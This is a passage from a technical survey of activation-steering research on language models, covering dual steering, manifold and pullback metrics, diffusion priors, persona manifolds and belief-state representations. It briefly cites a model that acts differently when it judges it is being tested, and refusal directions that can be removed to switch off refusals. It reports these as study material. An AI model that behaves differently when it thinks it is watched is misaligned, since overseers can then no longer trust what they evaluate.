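The right-hand side is the height of A at h′ above its tangent plane at h, which is called a Bregman divergence. The gradient ∇A(h) is the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the model's probabilities at h. Park and colleagues write it as φ(h) and call it the dual coordinate. If A curves upwards in every direction, each distribution has exactly one h and one φ, so either one identifies the distribution.

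Straight lines in the two coordinate systems mean different things. In a model that matches captions to pictures, for example, averaging the values of h for "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures that suit both captions, such as one of a black-and-white dog, while averaging the values of φ spreads the probability over pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs.

Now suppose that a linear probe β reads the concept, so that the probability of "female" depends only on β · h. The usual method, which the paper calls Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of β to h. Dual steering adds it to φ:

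φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ

Theorem 3.1 explains why. Fixing the desired concept probability confines h′ to the flat surface β · h′ = c. If some point on that surface minimises the divergence from the original distribution, dual steering reaches it. The proof uses the gradient of KL(P_h ‖ P_h′) with respect to h′, which is φ(h′) − φ(h). At a minimum on the surface, this gradient must be perpendicular to the surface, and therefore parallel to β.

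An example with three tokens shows the difference. Let h = (x, k), and let the logits be −x for "father", x for "mother" and k for "friend". At x = −4 and k = 2, "father" has 88% of the probability, "friend" 12% and "mother" almost none. The steerer wants "father" and "mother" to be equally likely, which requires x = 0.

- Euclidean steering changes only x and ends at (0, 2). "Friend" now has 79%, and "father" and "mother" have 11% each.
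- The dual coordinate is φ = (P(mother) − P(father), P(friend)). Dual steering changes only its first entry, so "friend" stays at 12% and the other two get 44% each. The activation ends at about (0, −1.31).

The dual edit is larger than the Euclidean one by the usual measure, length (5.2 against 4), but it affects "friend" less.

### The factorisation assumption

So far, the theorem shows that dual steering minimises the total divergence, including the part that the steerer wants. To show that it also minimises the unwanted part, Park and colleagues assume that the distribution is concept-factorisable. The vocabulary must consist of pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", plus neutral tokens such as "friend", and every pair must split its probability in the same ratio. For example, probabilities of 30% and 10% for "father" and "mother",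 15% and 5% for "uncle" and "aunt", and 40% for "friend" satisfy the assumption, because both pairs split three to one. Swapping the figures for "uncle" and "aunt" would violate it.

When the assumption holds both at the start and all over the surface β · h′ = c, the divergence splits exactly:

total divergence = (initial probability of all the pairs) × (divergence of the concept) + (off-target divergence)

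The first factor depends only on the starting point, and the desired concept probability fixes the second. Only the last term can vary, so minimising the total minimises the off-target change. If the two distributions were swapped, the first factor would be the probability of the pairs after steering. Moving probability from the pairs to neutral tokens could then lower the total, and Park and colleagues attribute the leakage under Euclidean steering to this.

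Real contexts often break the assumption. After "She thanked her", the ratio of "father" to "mother" need not equal the ratio of "uncle" to "aunt". The assumption about the probe is also strong, since it requires the concept probability to be the same everywhere on the surface. It did not hold in the experiments, where activations on the dual path typically had a lower concept probability than natural ones at the same position along the probe.

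### Results with Gemma and MetaCLIP

There is also a practical obstacle. The dual coordinate is an average of unembedding rows, so it can't leave the region that those rows span, and adding tβ may ask it to. The algorithm therefore takes small steps in h, solving

(C + αI)v = β

for each direction v, where C is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction and I is the identity matrix. If the model is sure that the next word is "father" or "uncle", C contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and without the term αI the equation would have no usable solution. This is Tikhonov's remedy again, with α = 0.005. In such a case the first steps resemble Euclidean steering, until "mother" has enough probability to register.

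For the language experiments, Park and colleagues took final-layer activations of Gemma-3-4B from 10,000 web texts and built more than 300 token pairs. The concepts included changing a verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and an English word to French. They kept contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. Computing C from the 20,000 most likely of the 262,000 tokens caused almost no error. Each run continued until the concept probability reached 99.99%.

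For images, they used MetaCLIP-2, which scores how well pictures match a caption. Applying softmax to these scores gives a distribution over pictures instead of words. The concepts included yellow to green for synthetic shapes and carrot to broccoli for photographs. In both models, they tracked the total probability of the pairs, the off-target divergence, and shifts in the ranking of off-target items.

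Both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering disturbed the rest less on all three measures. Euclidean steering from "a photo of one cat" towards dogs passed through a stage where the top result was a picture of both a cat and a dog. In a Gemma example meant to change "maintain" to "maintains", Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" on the way.

The advantage of dual over Euclidean steering depends on the vector. Park and colleagues tried two probes, the difference between average values of φ and the ordinary difference between average activations. With the ordinary difference, the most common steering recipe, Euclidean steering also kept off-target divergence low for several concepts, although the ranking of the other tokens could still shift substantially. Switching from Euclidean to dual steering therefore matters less for someone who already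 uses ordinary difference-of-means vectors.

The theorem also applies only to the final activation, where almost none of the model's computation remains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers with a pullback metric, which uses the Jacobian to measure how much a small edit there changes the output. They look for the edit that changes the concept by a set amount while changing the output as little as possible under this metric. When some directions have no measured effect on the output, the output penalty alone can't select a single edit, so they choose the tied edit with the smallest Euclidean length.

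They tested this on verb endings, comparing methods at the same concept probability. To isolate the effect of the output-based cost, they also ran their own procedure with plain length instead of that cost. This raised the off-target divergence by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B, the last two at early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference was not significant. Even where the method helped, plain length did better in 13% to 30% of cases. These comparisons cover only the next token, so an edit that scores well on them could still change later tokens.

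### A learned model of activations

None of these penalties contains information about which activations a model actually produces. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learn this from data in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They collected one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text, then used them to train a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images by removing noise in stages.

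In training, the software mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network sees the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. For steering, the procedure is:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
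2. Mix the result with an equal proportion of noise (t = 0.5).
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps, and pass the cleaned activation to the next layer.

The noise blurs the details of the edited activation, and the network replaces them with details typical of real activations. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

Luo and colleagues checked the network by comparing 50,000 generated activations with real ones, using a distance based on their means and covariances. The lowest distance was 0.53 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 5.93 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.22 and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. The learned prior is therefore only approximately right. Adding noise to unsteered activations of the larger model and then removing it with the network raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, while passing them through a sparse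 autoencoder raised it by 0.20.

The steering results concern the trade-off between expressing a concept and writing fluently. Language models judged most of the outputs:

- With 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, cleaning the activations gave a stronger concept at the same fluency in Llama 8B.
- The same held for three personality traits in the chat version of the model, although the network had learned only from the base version. For the "evil" trait, a steering strength of 3 with cleaning was as fluent as a strength of 2 without it.
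- For positive sentiment, strengths of 1.6 with cleaning and 1.2 without it were equally fluent. Given the opening "as a young child,", the uncleaned model repeated that it was a very good student, while the cleaned one began to recall a favourite story.

The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, where ordinary steering damages the text most. Text steered this strongly can still be poor. The matched "evil" replies scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, and both are hard to follow. The benefit also grew with the size and training of the diffusion model. The model's loss above an estimated floor halved with every 60-fold increase in computing power, and steering scores improved as the loss fell.

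The method doesn't guarantee a solution to F(h) = y, because the cleaning steps don't enforce the target output. An activation that gave exactly the Sunday distribution may no longer give it after cleaning. The noise is also random, so repeated runs give different activations. Each run samples a plausible state near the edited one and doesn't identify the most probable solution.

The learned prior also does not use the prompt. Luo and colleagues model each token's activation separately, without information about the rest of the text, so an activation can fit the prior even if it belongs to a very different sentence. They suggest supplying the noise-free activation as an extra input, which might preserve more of the original detail.

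### A unique solution need not be the model's own

We can use the toy model to compare the regularisers. Suppose the current activation is (0, 0, 3) and the target is a 71% probability for token A, which any h with 2h₁ − 0.1h₂ = 0.9 achieves. Suppose also that the activations the model produces on its own always satisfy h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 3 − 2h₁.

| Rule | Selected state | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
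| Shortest activation | (0.449, −0.022, 0) | States near zero are preferable |
| Smallest Euclidean change, or null directions held fixed | (0.449, −0.022, 3) | Whatever doesn't affect the target should stay as it was |
| Sparsest change | (0.45, 0, 3) | The concept occupies few coordinates |
| Smallest change in the output | None, since all solutions tie | Only the output matters |
| Most probable under natural activations | (0.45, 0, 2.1) | The model of natural activations is accurate |

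All four selected states give token A the same probability, and each is the only solution to its own problem. Only the last is one the model would have reached by itself. The second and third rules fail because they leave h₃ at 3, since the target doesn't depend on it. In the model's own computation, h₃ changes with h₁. If a later answer depended on whether h₃ was above 2.5, the edited state and the naturally computed one would lead to different answers there, despite giving the same first answer.

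The last rule succeeds here because only one natural state produces the target. The weekday question has at least two candidates, one with a different count and one with a different starting day. A prior learned from web text would assign higher probability to whichever kind of state is more common in that text, but only the steerer can specify whether the count or the starting day should change.

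## Natural solutions and the activation manifold

Favouring states that the model could reach by itself requires knowing where those states lie. Here, an activation or output distribution is natural if it is close to one that the unedited model produces. The definition requires only closeness because prompts almost never reproduce an edited activation exactly.

An unnatural activation can produce a natural output, as in the three-number model, so a steered model's activations may be unnatural even when its answers look natural.

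### Steering an inferred average

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, so its predictions for the next number form a curve to compare with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two match closely. The researchers collected activations at the commas, where the model is about to predict a number, for lists with averages from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. As the average rises, the activations trace a smooth but strongly curved path.

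Two methods steered a model's last-layer activations to move its predicted average from 300 towards 700. The first added a multiple of the difference of means, which moved the activation in a straight line. By the time the predicted average reached 500, the variance had grown far beyond its normal value. The second followed a spline, a smooth curve through the mean activations for each average, and moved the predicted average while largely preserving the variance.

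The straight path would not widen an exactly normal distribution. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, and averaging the parabolas centred on 300 and 700 gives a parabola centred on 500 with the same width. Averaging two last-layer activations averages their logits, apart from the final normalisation, which can only make the result narrower. The widening must therefore come from places where the model's distributions aren't normal, probably the tails. Suppose the model never gives any number less than 0.25% (about e⁻⁶) of the peak's probability. At the midpoint, the logits for 300 and 700 are then only one unit below the logit for 500, as they would be in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 141, instead of two units below. Such a floor would hardly be visible at either end of the path.

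The wide distribution is unnatural only by comparison with lists whose average stays constant, because the unedited model also produces wide distributions while it adjusts to a change in the average. In another experiment, the list's average switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted average adjusted quickly, but the variance of its predicted distribution first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle.

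Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes that estimate the average from an activation. Moving along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 widened the distribution too. Following the probes gradually from one average to the next preserved the spread, but only for averages between about 300 and 500. They could not predict the activations for new combinations of average and spread by adding a curve for the average to a curve for the spread. All these results concern lists of numbers.

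### Fitting the two manifolds

Wurgaft and colleagues applied the same idea to words. They used four tasks: weekdays (49 questions), months (84), letters (48) and ages (909). All their edits were at the last position of layer 28 in Llama 3.1 8B, where only the last few of the 32 layers remain. They fitted a curve to the activations in three steps:

1. Reduce each activation to 64 numbers with PCA, keeping the directions along which the task's activations vary most.
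2. Average the activations of all questions with the same right answer, which gives seven centroids for the weekdays.
3. Fit a cubic spline through the centroids, as a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

The result is the activation manifold. To get the behaviour manifold, they averaged the output distributions in the same way, took the square root of each probability and fitted another spline. The square roots turn the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q into an ordinary distance:

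d_H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This distance gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Raising a probability from 0 to 1% changes its square root by 0.1, while raising it from 50% to 51% changes the square root by only 0.007. Because probabilities sum to one, their square roots lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the fitting procedure keeps the spline on that sphere.

Distances along the two manifolds correlate at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. With straight-line activation distances, the correlations fall to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

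The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than the weekday and month results. For letters and ages, both splines used the known order of the items as their coordinate. If two open curves pass through the same items in the same order at fairly even spacing, distances along them will correlate strongly whatever their shapes. For weekdays and months, the order along the activation manifold came from the activations themselves.

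### Steering along the activation manifold

Manifold steering moves the activation along the fitted curve from one centroid to another. Wurgaft and colleagues compared it with linear steering, using 50 points along each path and the same 16 prompts. Manifold steering moved the probability through neighbouring days in order, while linear steering made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some linear paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer.

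They scored each path by its output energy. The overlap between two distributions is the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ) over all outcomes, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no outcomes. The negative logarithm of the overlap is the Bhattacharyya distance. The energy adds up this distance from each of the 50 outputs to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, so a low energy means natural outputs. Dividing the energy by 50 and converting back gives a typical overlap:

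| Task | Energy, manifold | Energy, linear | Typical overlap, manifold | Typical overlap, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95% | 87% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90% | 76% |

Manifold steering was better in every task, by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0. For weekdays and months, though, the outputs of linear steering were also close to natural on average. That average includes points near the ends of the path, where both methods do well, so linear steering is worse than its average in the middle of the path.

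The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they changed. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a point on the line between centroids, while manifold steering replaced only the part inside the 64-dimensional subspace and left the rest unchanged. Part of the energy gap could therefore come from linear steering erasing information about the prompt.

This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The activations for 49 weekday questions can vary in at most 48 dimensions, so a 64-dimensional subspace fitted to them would contain all the differences between them, and both methods would leave the same values outside it. The same applies to the 48 letter questions. Yet the gap is about as large for weekdays and letters as for months and ages, where some differences between prompts can fall outside the subspace.

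Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks with both methods confined to a 64-dimensional subspace. The advantage almost disappeared (these energies are not on the same scale as those above):

| Task | Energy, spline | Energy, linear |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 | 0.1014 |
| Months | 0.1152 | 0.1116 |
| Letters | 0.0232 | 0.0261 |
| Ages | 0.2076 | 0.1882 |

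However, neither method steered well in this study. The target day had an average probability of only 5% at the end of the weekday paths, and a weekday was the most likely token at fewer than 5% of the points along them. If both paths fail to produce weekdays, we can learn little from their similar energies about which path is more natural. Oozeer and colleagues also used 21 wordings of each question, so much of their subspace may have captured differences in wording.

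The letters task is more informative because a letter was the most likely token at about 80% of the points. On this task, the spline's energy was 11% lower than the straight line's, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found it 65% lower. A fair test would run both methods in the full space and again in the subspace, with endpoints that reliably give the target answer.

### Density and pullback metrics

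Wurgaft and colleagues describe the choice between steering methods as a choice of metric, a rule that sets the cost of a small step at each point in activation space. Given a metric G, the length of a path π is

L(π) = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

and the steerer takes the shortest path between two activations. They define three metrics:

- **The flat metric** is G = I, which makes a step cost the same everywhere and in every direction. The shortest paths are straight lines, so this gives linear steering.
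- **The density metric** is G = I / (α·density + β), where α and β are positive constants. Steps are cheap where natural activations are common and expensive where they are rare, so the shortest paths tend to follow the activation manifold.
- **The pullback metric** is G = JᵀgJ + εI, where J is the Jacobian of the forward map, g measures distances between outputs and ε is a small positive number. A step costs about as much as the change it causes in the output.

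The density metric uses the same kind of information as a generative prior. Wang and colleagues show that dual steering is the special case of the pullback metric in which no layers remain after the edit.

In the null space, where JᵀgJ is zero, only the term εI gives movement any length. Suppose the natural activations form a circle of radius 1 and the output depends only on the angle. Under the density metric, the best path from 0° to 90° is the quarter circle. Under the pullback metric without εI, changing the radius adds no length, so infinitely many paths tie. A very small ε breaks the tie in favour of less movement, and the resulting path cuts inside the circle, with a radius of about 0.75 halfway along. A straight line would have a radius of 0.71 there.

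Every output along this path is natural, but the activations between its endpoints are not. The density and pullback metrics would agree more closely if the output also depended on the radius, for example if a smaller radius made the answer less confident. How closely they agree in a real model depends on whether the output responds to the directions in which the activation manifold curves.

Oozeer and colleagues computed the pullback metric directly for the weekdays, with ε = 0.001 to keep the path from moving into the null space. The resulting paths had an energy of 0.0085, compared with 0.10 for the spline and straight line in the subspace, and a weekday was the most likely token at every point. A learned metric that takes less compute produced almost the same paths, differing on average by at most 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

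Unlike the two they were compared with, these paths replaced the full activation. Both optimisations also started from the same straight line in the full space, so they may agree partly because neither moved far from it. Without results for that straight line, we can't tell how much the metric contributed. On letters and ages, the learned metric's paths reached the target more strongly but had higher energies than both alternatives.

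### Solving for a path from its outputs

The pullback experiment of Wurgaft and colleagues solves the inverse problem directly. It fixes a sequence of natural outputs and asks whether the activations that produce them are natural too. For a path from Thursday to Sunday, it works as follows:

1. Take 20 evenly spaced distributions along the behaviour manifold from Thursday to Sunday. These are the target outputs.
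2. Represent the unknown activation path as a smooth spline through 10 control points. Each control point has 32 numbers, one for each of the first 32 principal components. The rest of the activation stays as the prompt left it.
3. Place the control points on the straight line between the Thursday and Sunday centroids.
4. Insert each of the 20 points on the path into 16 prompts whose right answer is Thursday, run the remaining layers, and measure the squared Hellinger distance between each output and its target.
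5. Adjust all the control points together to reduce the total error, using L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates how the gradient changes. Stop when the error barely improves.

To compare the result, the pullback path, with the path along the activation manifold, they measured the distance from each of its points to the nearest point on the manifold path. They summarised these distances as

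R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the manifold path) / (sum of squared distances to the pullback path's own average)

A value of 1 means that every point lies on the manifold path. They calculated the same score for the straight line between the centroids:

| Task | R², pullback path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
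| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Fitting the outputs moved the path towards the activation manifold in all four tasks. For weekdays, the remaining squared distance was 23% of the path's own spread, compared with 58% for the straight line. For ages, the fitted path's figure was still 53%.

The score can miss some departures from the manifold. It counts only the directions that account for 99% of the manifold path's variation, so the pullback path could leave the manifold in other directions without lowering R². It also compares each activation with the nearest point on the manifold path, so an activation could match the wrong stage of the path and still score well.

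The straight line is also a weak baseline for testing uniqueness, because it doesn't produce the target outputs. A better baseline would be other paths that do. If those also had high R² values, the outputs would largely determine the path, but if their values varied widely, the optimiser's settings would matter more.

### What the set-up contributed

Counting equations shows how much those settings restrict the solution. Each point on a weekday path has to match seven independent probabilities. With all 4,096 numbers free, 4,089 dimensions would remain. Allowing only 32 components to vary leaves 25. Using a spline with 10 control points reduces the freedom further, because 20 separate points would have 640 unknowns but the spline has only 320:

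| Task | Conditions per point | Conditions for 20 points, one prompt | Unknowns in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 140 | 320 |
| Months | 12 | 240 | 320 |
| Letters | 24 | 480 | 320 |
| Ages | 91 | 1,820 | 320 |

For a single prompt, the weekday path would still have at least 180 free dimensions and the month path at least 80. Letters and ages have more conditions than unknowns, so an exact match may not exist. However, many of those conditions have little effect on the error, because most letters or ages have almost no probability at any given point.

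Using 16 prompts adds conditions. For weekdays, at most seven of the prompts can be different, because only seven of the 49 questions have Thursday as their answer. This limits the total to 7 × 140 = 980 conditions, rather than the nominal 16 × 140 = 2,240. These conditions also overlap, since the same few layers process the inserted activation in each case. Depending on how much they overlap, the 320 unknowns could be fully determined or still partly free. Measuring the rank of the combined Jacobian would show which.

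Several of these choices favour natural activations before the optimiser uses any output. The optimiser can move only along the first 32 principal components, the directions in which natural activations vary most, so it can't use the thousands of directions in which they hardly vary. The spline allows only smooth paths, and the activation manifold is smooth. Averaging over prompts removes solutions that work for only one question.

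The straight-line start puts both ends of the path on natural centroids, but between them it favours the straight line over the curved manifold. If the forward map were linear, L-BFGS would leave directions that don't affect the output at their starting values, so the path would stay on the line in those directions. The increase in R² from 0.42 to 0.77 is therefore evidence that the outputs contain information about the curvature. The match could be imperfect partly because the outputs don't constrain some directions.

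The strongest evidence that the desired outputs aren't enough to find natural activations comes from a penalty that Wurgaft and colleagues added for the months, letters and ages tasks, but not for weekdays. It keeps the length of each activation close to a value interpolated between the lengths of the two centroids. They explain that it discourages the optimiser from drifting into a "high-norm shortcut basin", a region of very long activations that also reduce the output error. The optimiser could therefore find unnatural solutions even within 32 dimensions.

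The results therefore support the claim that matching natural outputs brings the path closer to the activation manifold when the search stays within the main directions of natural variation, follows a smooth path, starts between two natural states and, in most tasks, keeps to natural lengths. Removing these restrictions one at a time and starting from many different points could test whether matching the outputs is enough on its own.

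### The mountain-car test

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small video model trained on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The model predicts the next video frame. An encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and as the car's position changes, these activations follow a curve that almost closes on itself.

The researchers tested steering along the manifold by looking at the frames the model generated. Points on the straight line between two positions gave blurred or ambiguous cars, while points on the fitted curve gave a car that moved smoothly uphill. The frames are the model's own output, so this part of the test is independent of the fitted curve.

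The pullback test used a different output. The researchers defined a probability for each of 128 positions by measuring how far an activation z was from the corresponding point μ_b on the activation manifold:

F(z) = softmax(−‖z − μ_b‖ / 0.5), for b = 1, …, 128

The output map therefore already contains the activation manifold. The map also makes the inverse problem much easier than in a language model. The 128 probabilities sum to one, so they give 127 independent numbers for 64 unknowns, and distances to enough known points determine a location. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 128 positions so that the solution would be locally unique.

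The close match is expected given this map. The pullback paths were 0.29 from the activation manifold on average, compared with 0.20 for the path along the fitted curve and 2.22 for the straight line. When the researchers chose target outputs away from the behaviour manifold, the pullback path also left the activation manifold. The test shows that the optimiser can recover a natural path when the output determines the activation, but it does not show that a model's ordinary outputs determine its activations.

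### The case for a shared geometry and its limits

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that two findings support each other: moving through natural activations produces natural outputs, and searching for activations that produce natural outputs leads back towards natural activations. They conclude that the activation and output manifolds reflect one underlying structure, such as the cycle of the week, and that many failures of linear steering come from treating a curved space as flat. On this view, steering methods should look for the geometry of that space instead of a single direction.

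The link between activations and outputs also holds for an invented grid that the model can't have learned in training, so it doesn't depend on familiar sequences such as the weekdays. The researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-token random walk between neighbouring squares. They then fitted a two-dimensional surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the position along one axis of the grid and left the position along the other nearly unchanged, while linear steering jumped between squares.

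They also suggest that fitting a manifold to natural activations can help rule out degenerate explanations of how a model works. This is a good reason to use the manifold as a constraint, but it also implies that the constraint adds information the outputs lack.

The manifold does not always determine a single natural state. In a further experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The activations for each group formed a separate loop, and the model's answers were less certain in the groups with larger numbers. A single loop therefore averages over a range of natural activations for each day.

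Averaging also obscures how the model reached its answer. The Sunday centroid averages over both "six days after Monday" and "four days after Wednesday", so moving to it does not favour changing the count over changing the starting day. The researchers chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the answer, and they list control over intermediate steps as future work.

They name other limits too. The tasks use simple concepts with a known order, and the output is the concept itself. A trait such as flattery has no list of answer tokens and may show only over a whole reply, whereas these experiments measure a single next token. The method also requires specifying how a concept's values relate to one another, which nobody knows for many concepts.

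### Personas and refusals

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested a related method on personality in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model about 2,000 character descriptions, including 500 of literary characters, and asked 40 questions in each role. For each character, they averaged the activations at the end of the replies and subtracted the activations produced by a neutral prompt. The resulting points varied in roughly 15 to 23 dimensions.

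To steer from one character to another, the researchers linked each point to its neighbours and found the shortest route through the network, counting steps as longer in directions where characters rarely differ. They then smoothed the route and added vectors along it to the model's activations. The comparison used 10 intermediate points for each pair of characters and at least 20 turns of dialogue at each point.

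The curved route helped most for pairs where it differed most from a straight line. For these pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, replies at the same intermediate point had an average similarity of 0.72 with the curved route and 0.58 with linear steering. Personality scores moved in the intended direction in 69% of steps with the curved route, compared with 52% for linear steering. The methods performed about equally when the route was nearly straight. Three people rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues, giving the curved route an average of 3.82 out of 5 and linear steering 3.41.

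This is some evidence that curved paths help with abstract traits and longer outputs, but it is less clear that the steered activations were natural. Xu and colleagues report that the curved route stayed closer to known characters, but they measured closeness with the same distance they used to choose the route. Their points are also average differences from a neutral prompt, and adding one to an activation mid-conversation may not produce a natural activation. They did not test the inverse by starting from natural outputs and solving for the activations.

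Some behaviours may not need a curved path. Wang and Miehling describe earlier work in which Arditi and colleagues controlled refusals by adding a single direction to the activations or removing it from them. Other work has found several independent directions for refusal, and Wang and Miehling note that these earlier studies leave it unclear how many directions steering needs. Controlling a behaviour with a straight edit also doesn't show whether the model would reach the edited state by itself.

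## Matching an output and changing a disposition

A steerer who says that an edit changed the model could mean four different things. Take the steering vector that made a test-aware model act during a test as if it were deployed. The vector might have changed:

- the next output, meaning the probabilities of the next token on one prompt
- an internal variable that carries a belief, here the model's estimate that it is in a test
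- the behaviour of the steered system, meaning the model with the vector switched on, across many situations, including untested ones
- the disposition of the unsteered model, meaning what it does across those situations with the vector switched off.

Steering alone can't change the unsteered model's disposition, because the weights stay the same. Once the steering vector is removed, the model computes the same thing from the original prompt as it did before steering. Text that the model wrote under steering can still affect later replies if it stays in the conversation, but only because it changes the input. Training the model on its steered replies could change its disposition, because training changes the weights.

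An edit can achieve any one of the other three without achieving the rest. "Belief" here means only an estimate that the model forms from the text and uses to predict what comes next.

### Two hidden states, one prediction

Suppose a source writes symbols in pairs, and the first symbol of each pair is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second symbol is the same as the first if the source is in its "repeat" state, and different if it is in its "flip" state. The source never changes state, and a model that reads the sequence has to estimate the probability p that the state is "repeat". The next pair is then 00 or 11 with probability p/2 each, and 01 or 10 with probability (1 − p)/2 each.

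At the start of a pair, the next symbol is 0 with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is, so a steerer who matches this output learns nothing about p. After a 0, however, the probability of another 0 is p, so the belief strongly affects the prediction one symbol later.

Suppose the model has p = 0.9 and the steerer wants it to behave as if the source were flipping. One edit lowers p itself to 0.1. Another swaps the logits for 0 and 1 at the last layer when the model is about to write the second symbol of a pair.

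| Edit | Chance of 0 at the start of a pair | Chance of 0 after a 0 | Belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Lower p | 50% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Swap the last logits | 50% | 10% | 0.9 |

The first symbol doesn't distinguish any of these systems. Whole pairs show that there was an edit, but not which one. Asking about the source might identify the edit, since the model with swapped logits could still answer that the source repeats itself.

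### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, showed that small transformers keep distinctions of this kind. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A reader who knows the process but can't see its state can at best hold a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, η, and Bayes' rule updates it after each token x:

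η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given hidden state to another while emitting x.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states: about to write 0, about to write 1, and about to write a random bit. Three different belief states make 0 and 1 equally likely as the next symbol, but they give different probabilities for the next two symbols:

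| Symbols seen so far | Belief (0, 1, random) | Next symbol is 0 | Next two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 00: 1/6, 01: 1/3, 10: 1/3, 11: 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 01: 1/2, 10: 1/4, 11: 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 00: 1/2, 10: 1/2 |

The researchers looked for belief states inside a transformer by recording its residual stream activations a on every possible input and fitting a linear map, η ≈ Wa + c, from the activations to the correct beliefs. For a different process with three hidden states, two dimensions of the 64-dimensional final residual stream reproduced the fractal that the correct beliefs form. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs across inputs, so it wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

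The result most relevant to steering comes from a process that writes two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). If the transformer represented only its next prediction, states with the same prediction would have the same representation.

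All 36 states were recoverable only from the combined activations of every layer, and the final layer represented them poorly. That layer only has to produce the next token, so it can merge beliefs that give the same prediction for that token. Someone who steers a model by matching a final-layer activation may therefore be matching a state that no longer contains the belief.

The transformers learned these distinctions even though their training rewarded only next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues explain that a difference that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, which a model that had discarded the difference would predict less well. They acknowledge that their processes were small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and that they showed the transformer represents beliefs but not that it uses this representation for updating.

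### Where a belief is stored

The argument about later tokens doesn't require any one activation to contain the belief, because attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens again. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past would. The paper notes that next-token training doesn't guarantee that a position's final activation is such a summary. It must be one if the final activation at each position, together with the next token, is also enough to predict the final activation at the next position, and the paper adds this condition to the training objective.

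An ordinary transformer processing the repeat-or-flip sequence need not compute p before the second symbol of a pair. It could compute p only then, by attending to the earlier pairs. In that case, editing p one position earlier would have no effect, even if a linear map could recover p there.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs. Bayes' rule takes the tokens one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel. The attention block therefore starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for more distant ones. The feed-forward block then converts the total into approximately the correct belief. The activations form a different pattern before the feed-forward block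 than after it, so a belief direction found at one point may not work at the other. Later positions in a one-layer model recompute the belief from the tokens and don't use the finished belief from earlier positions, so editing a finished belief would change only one prediction.

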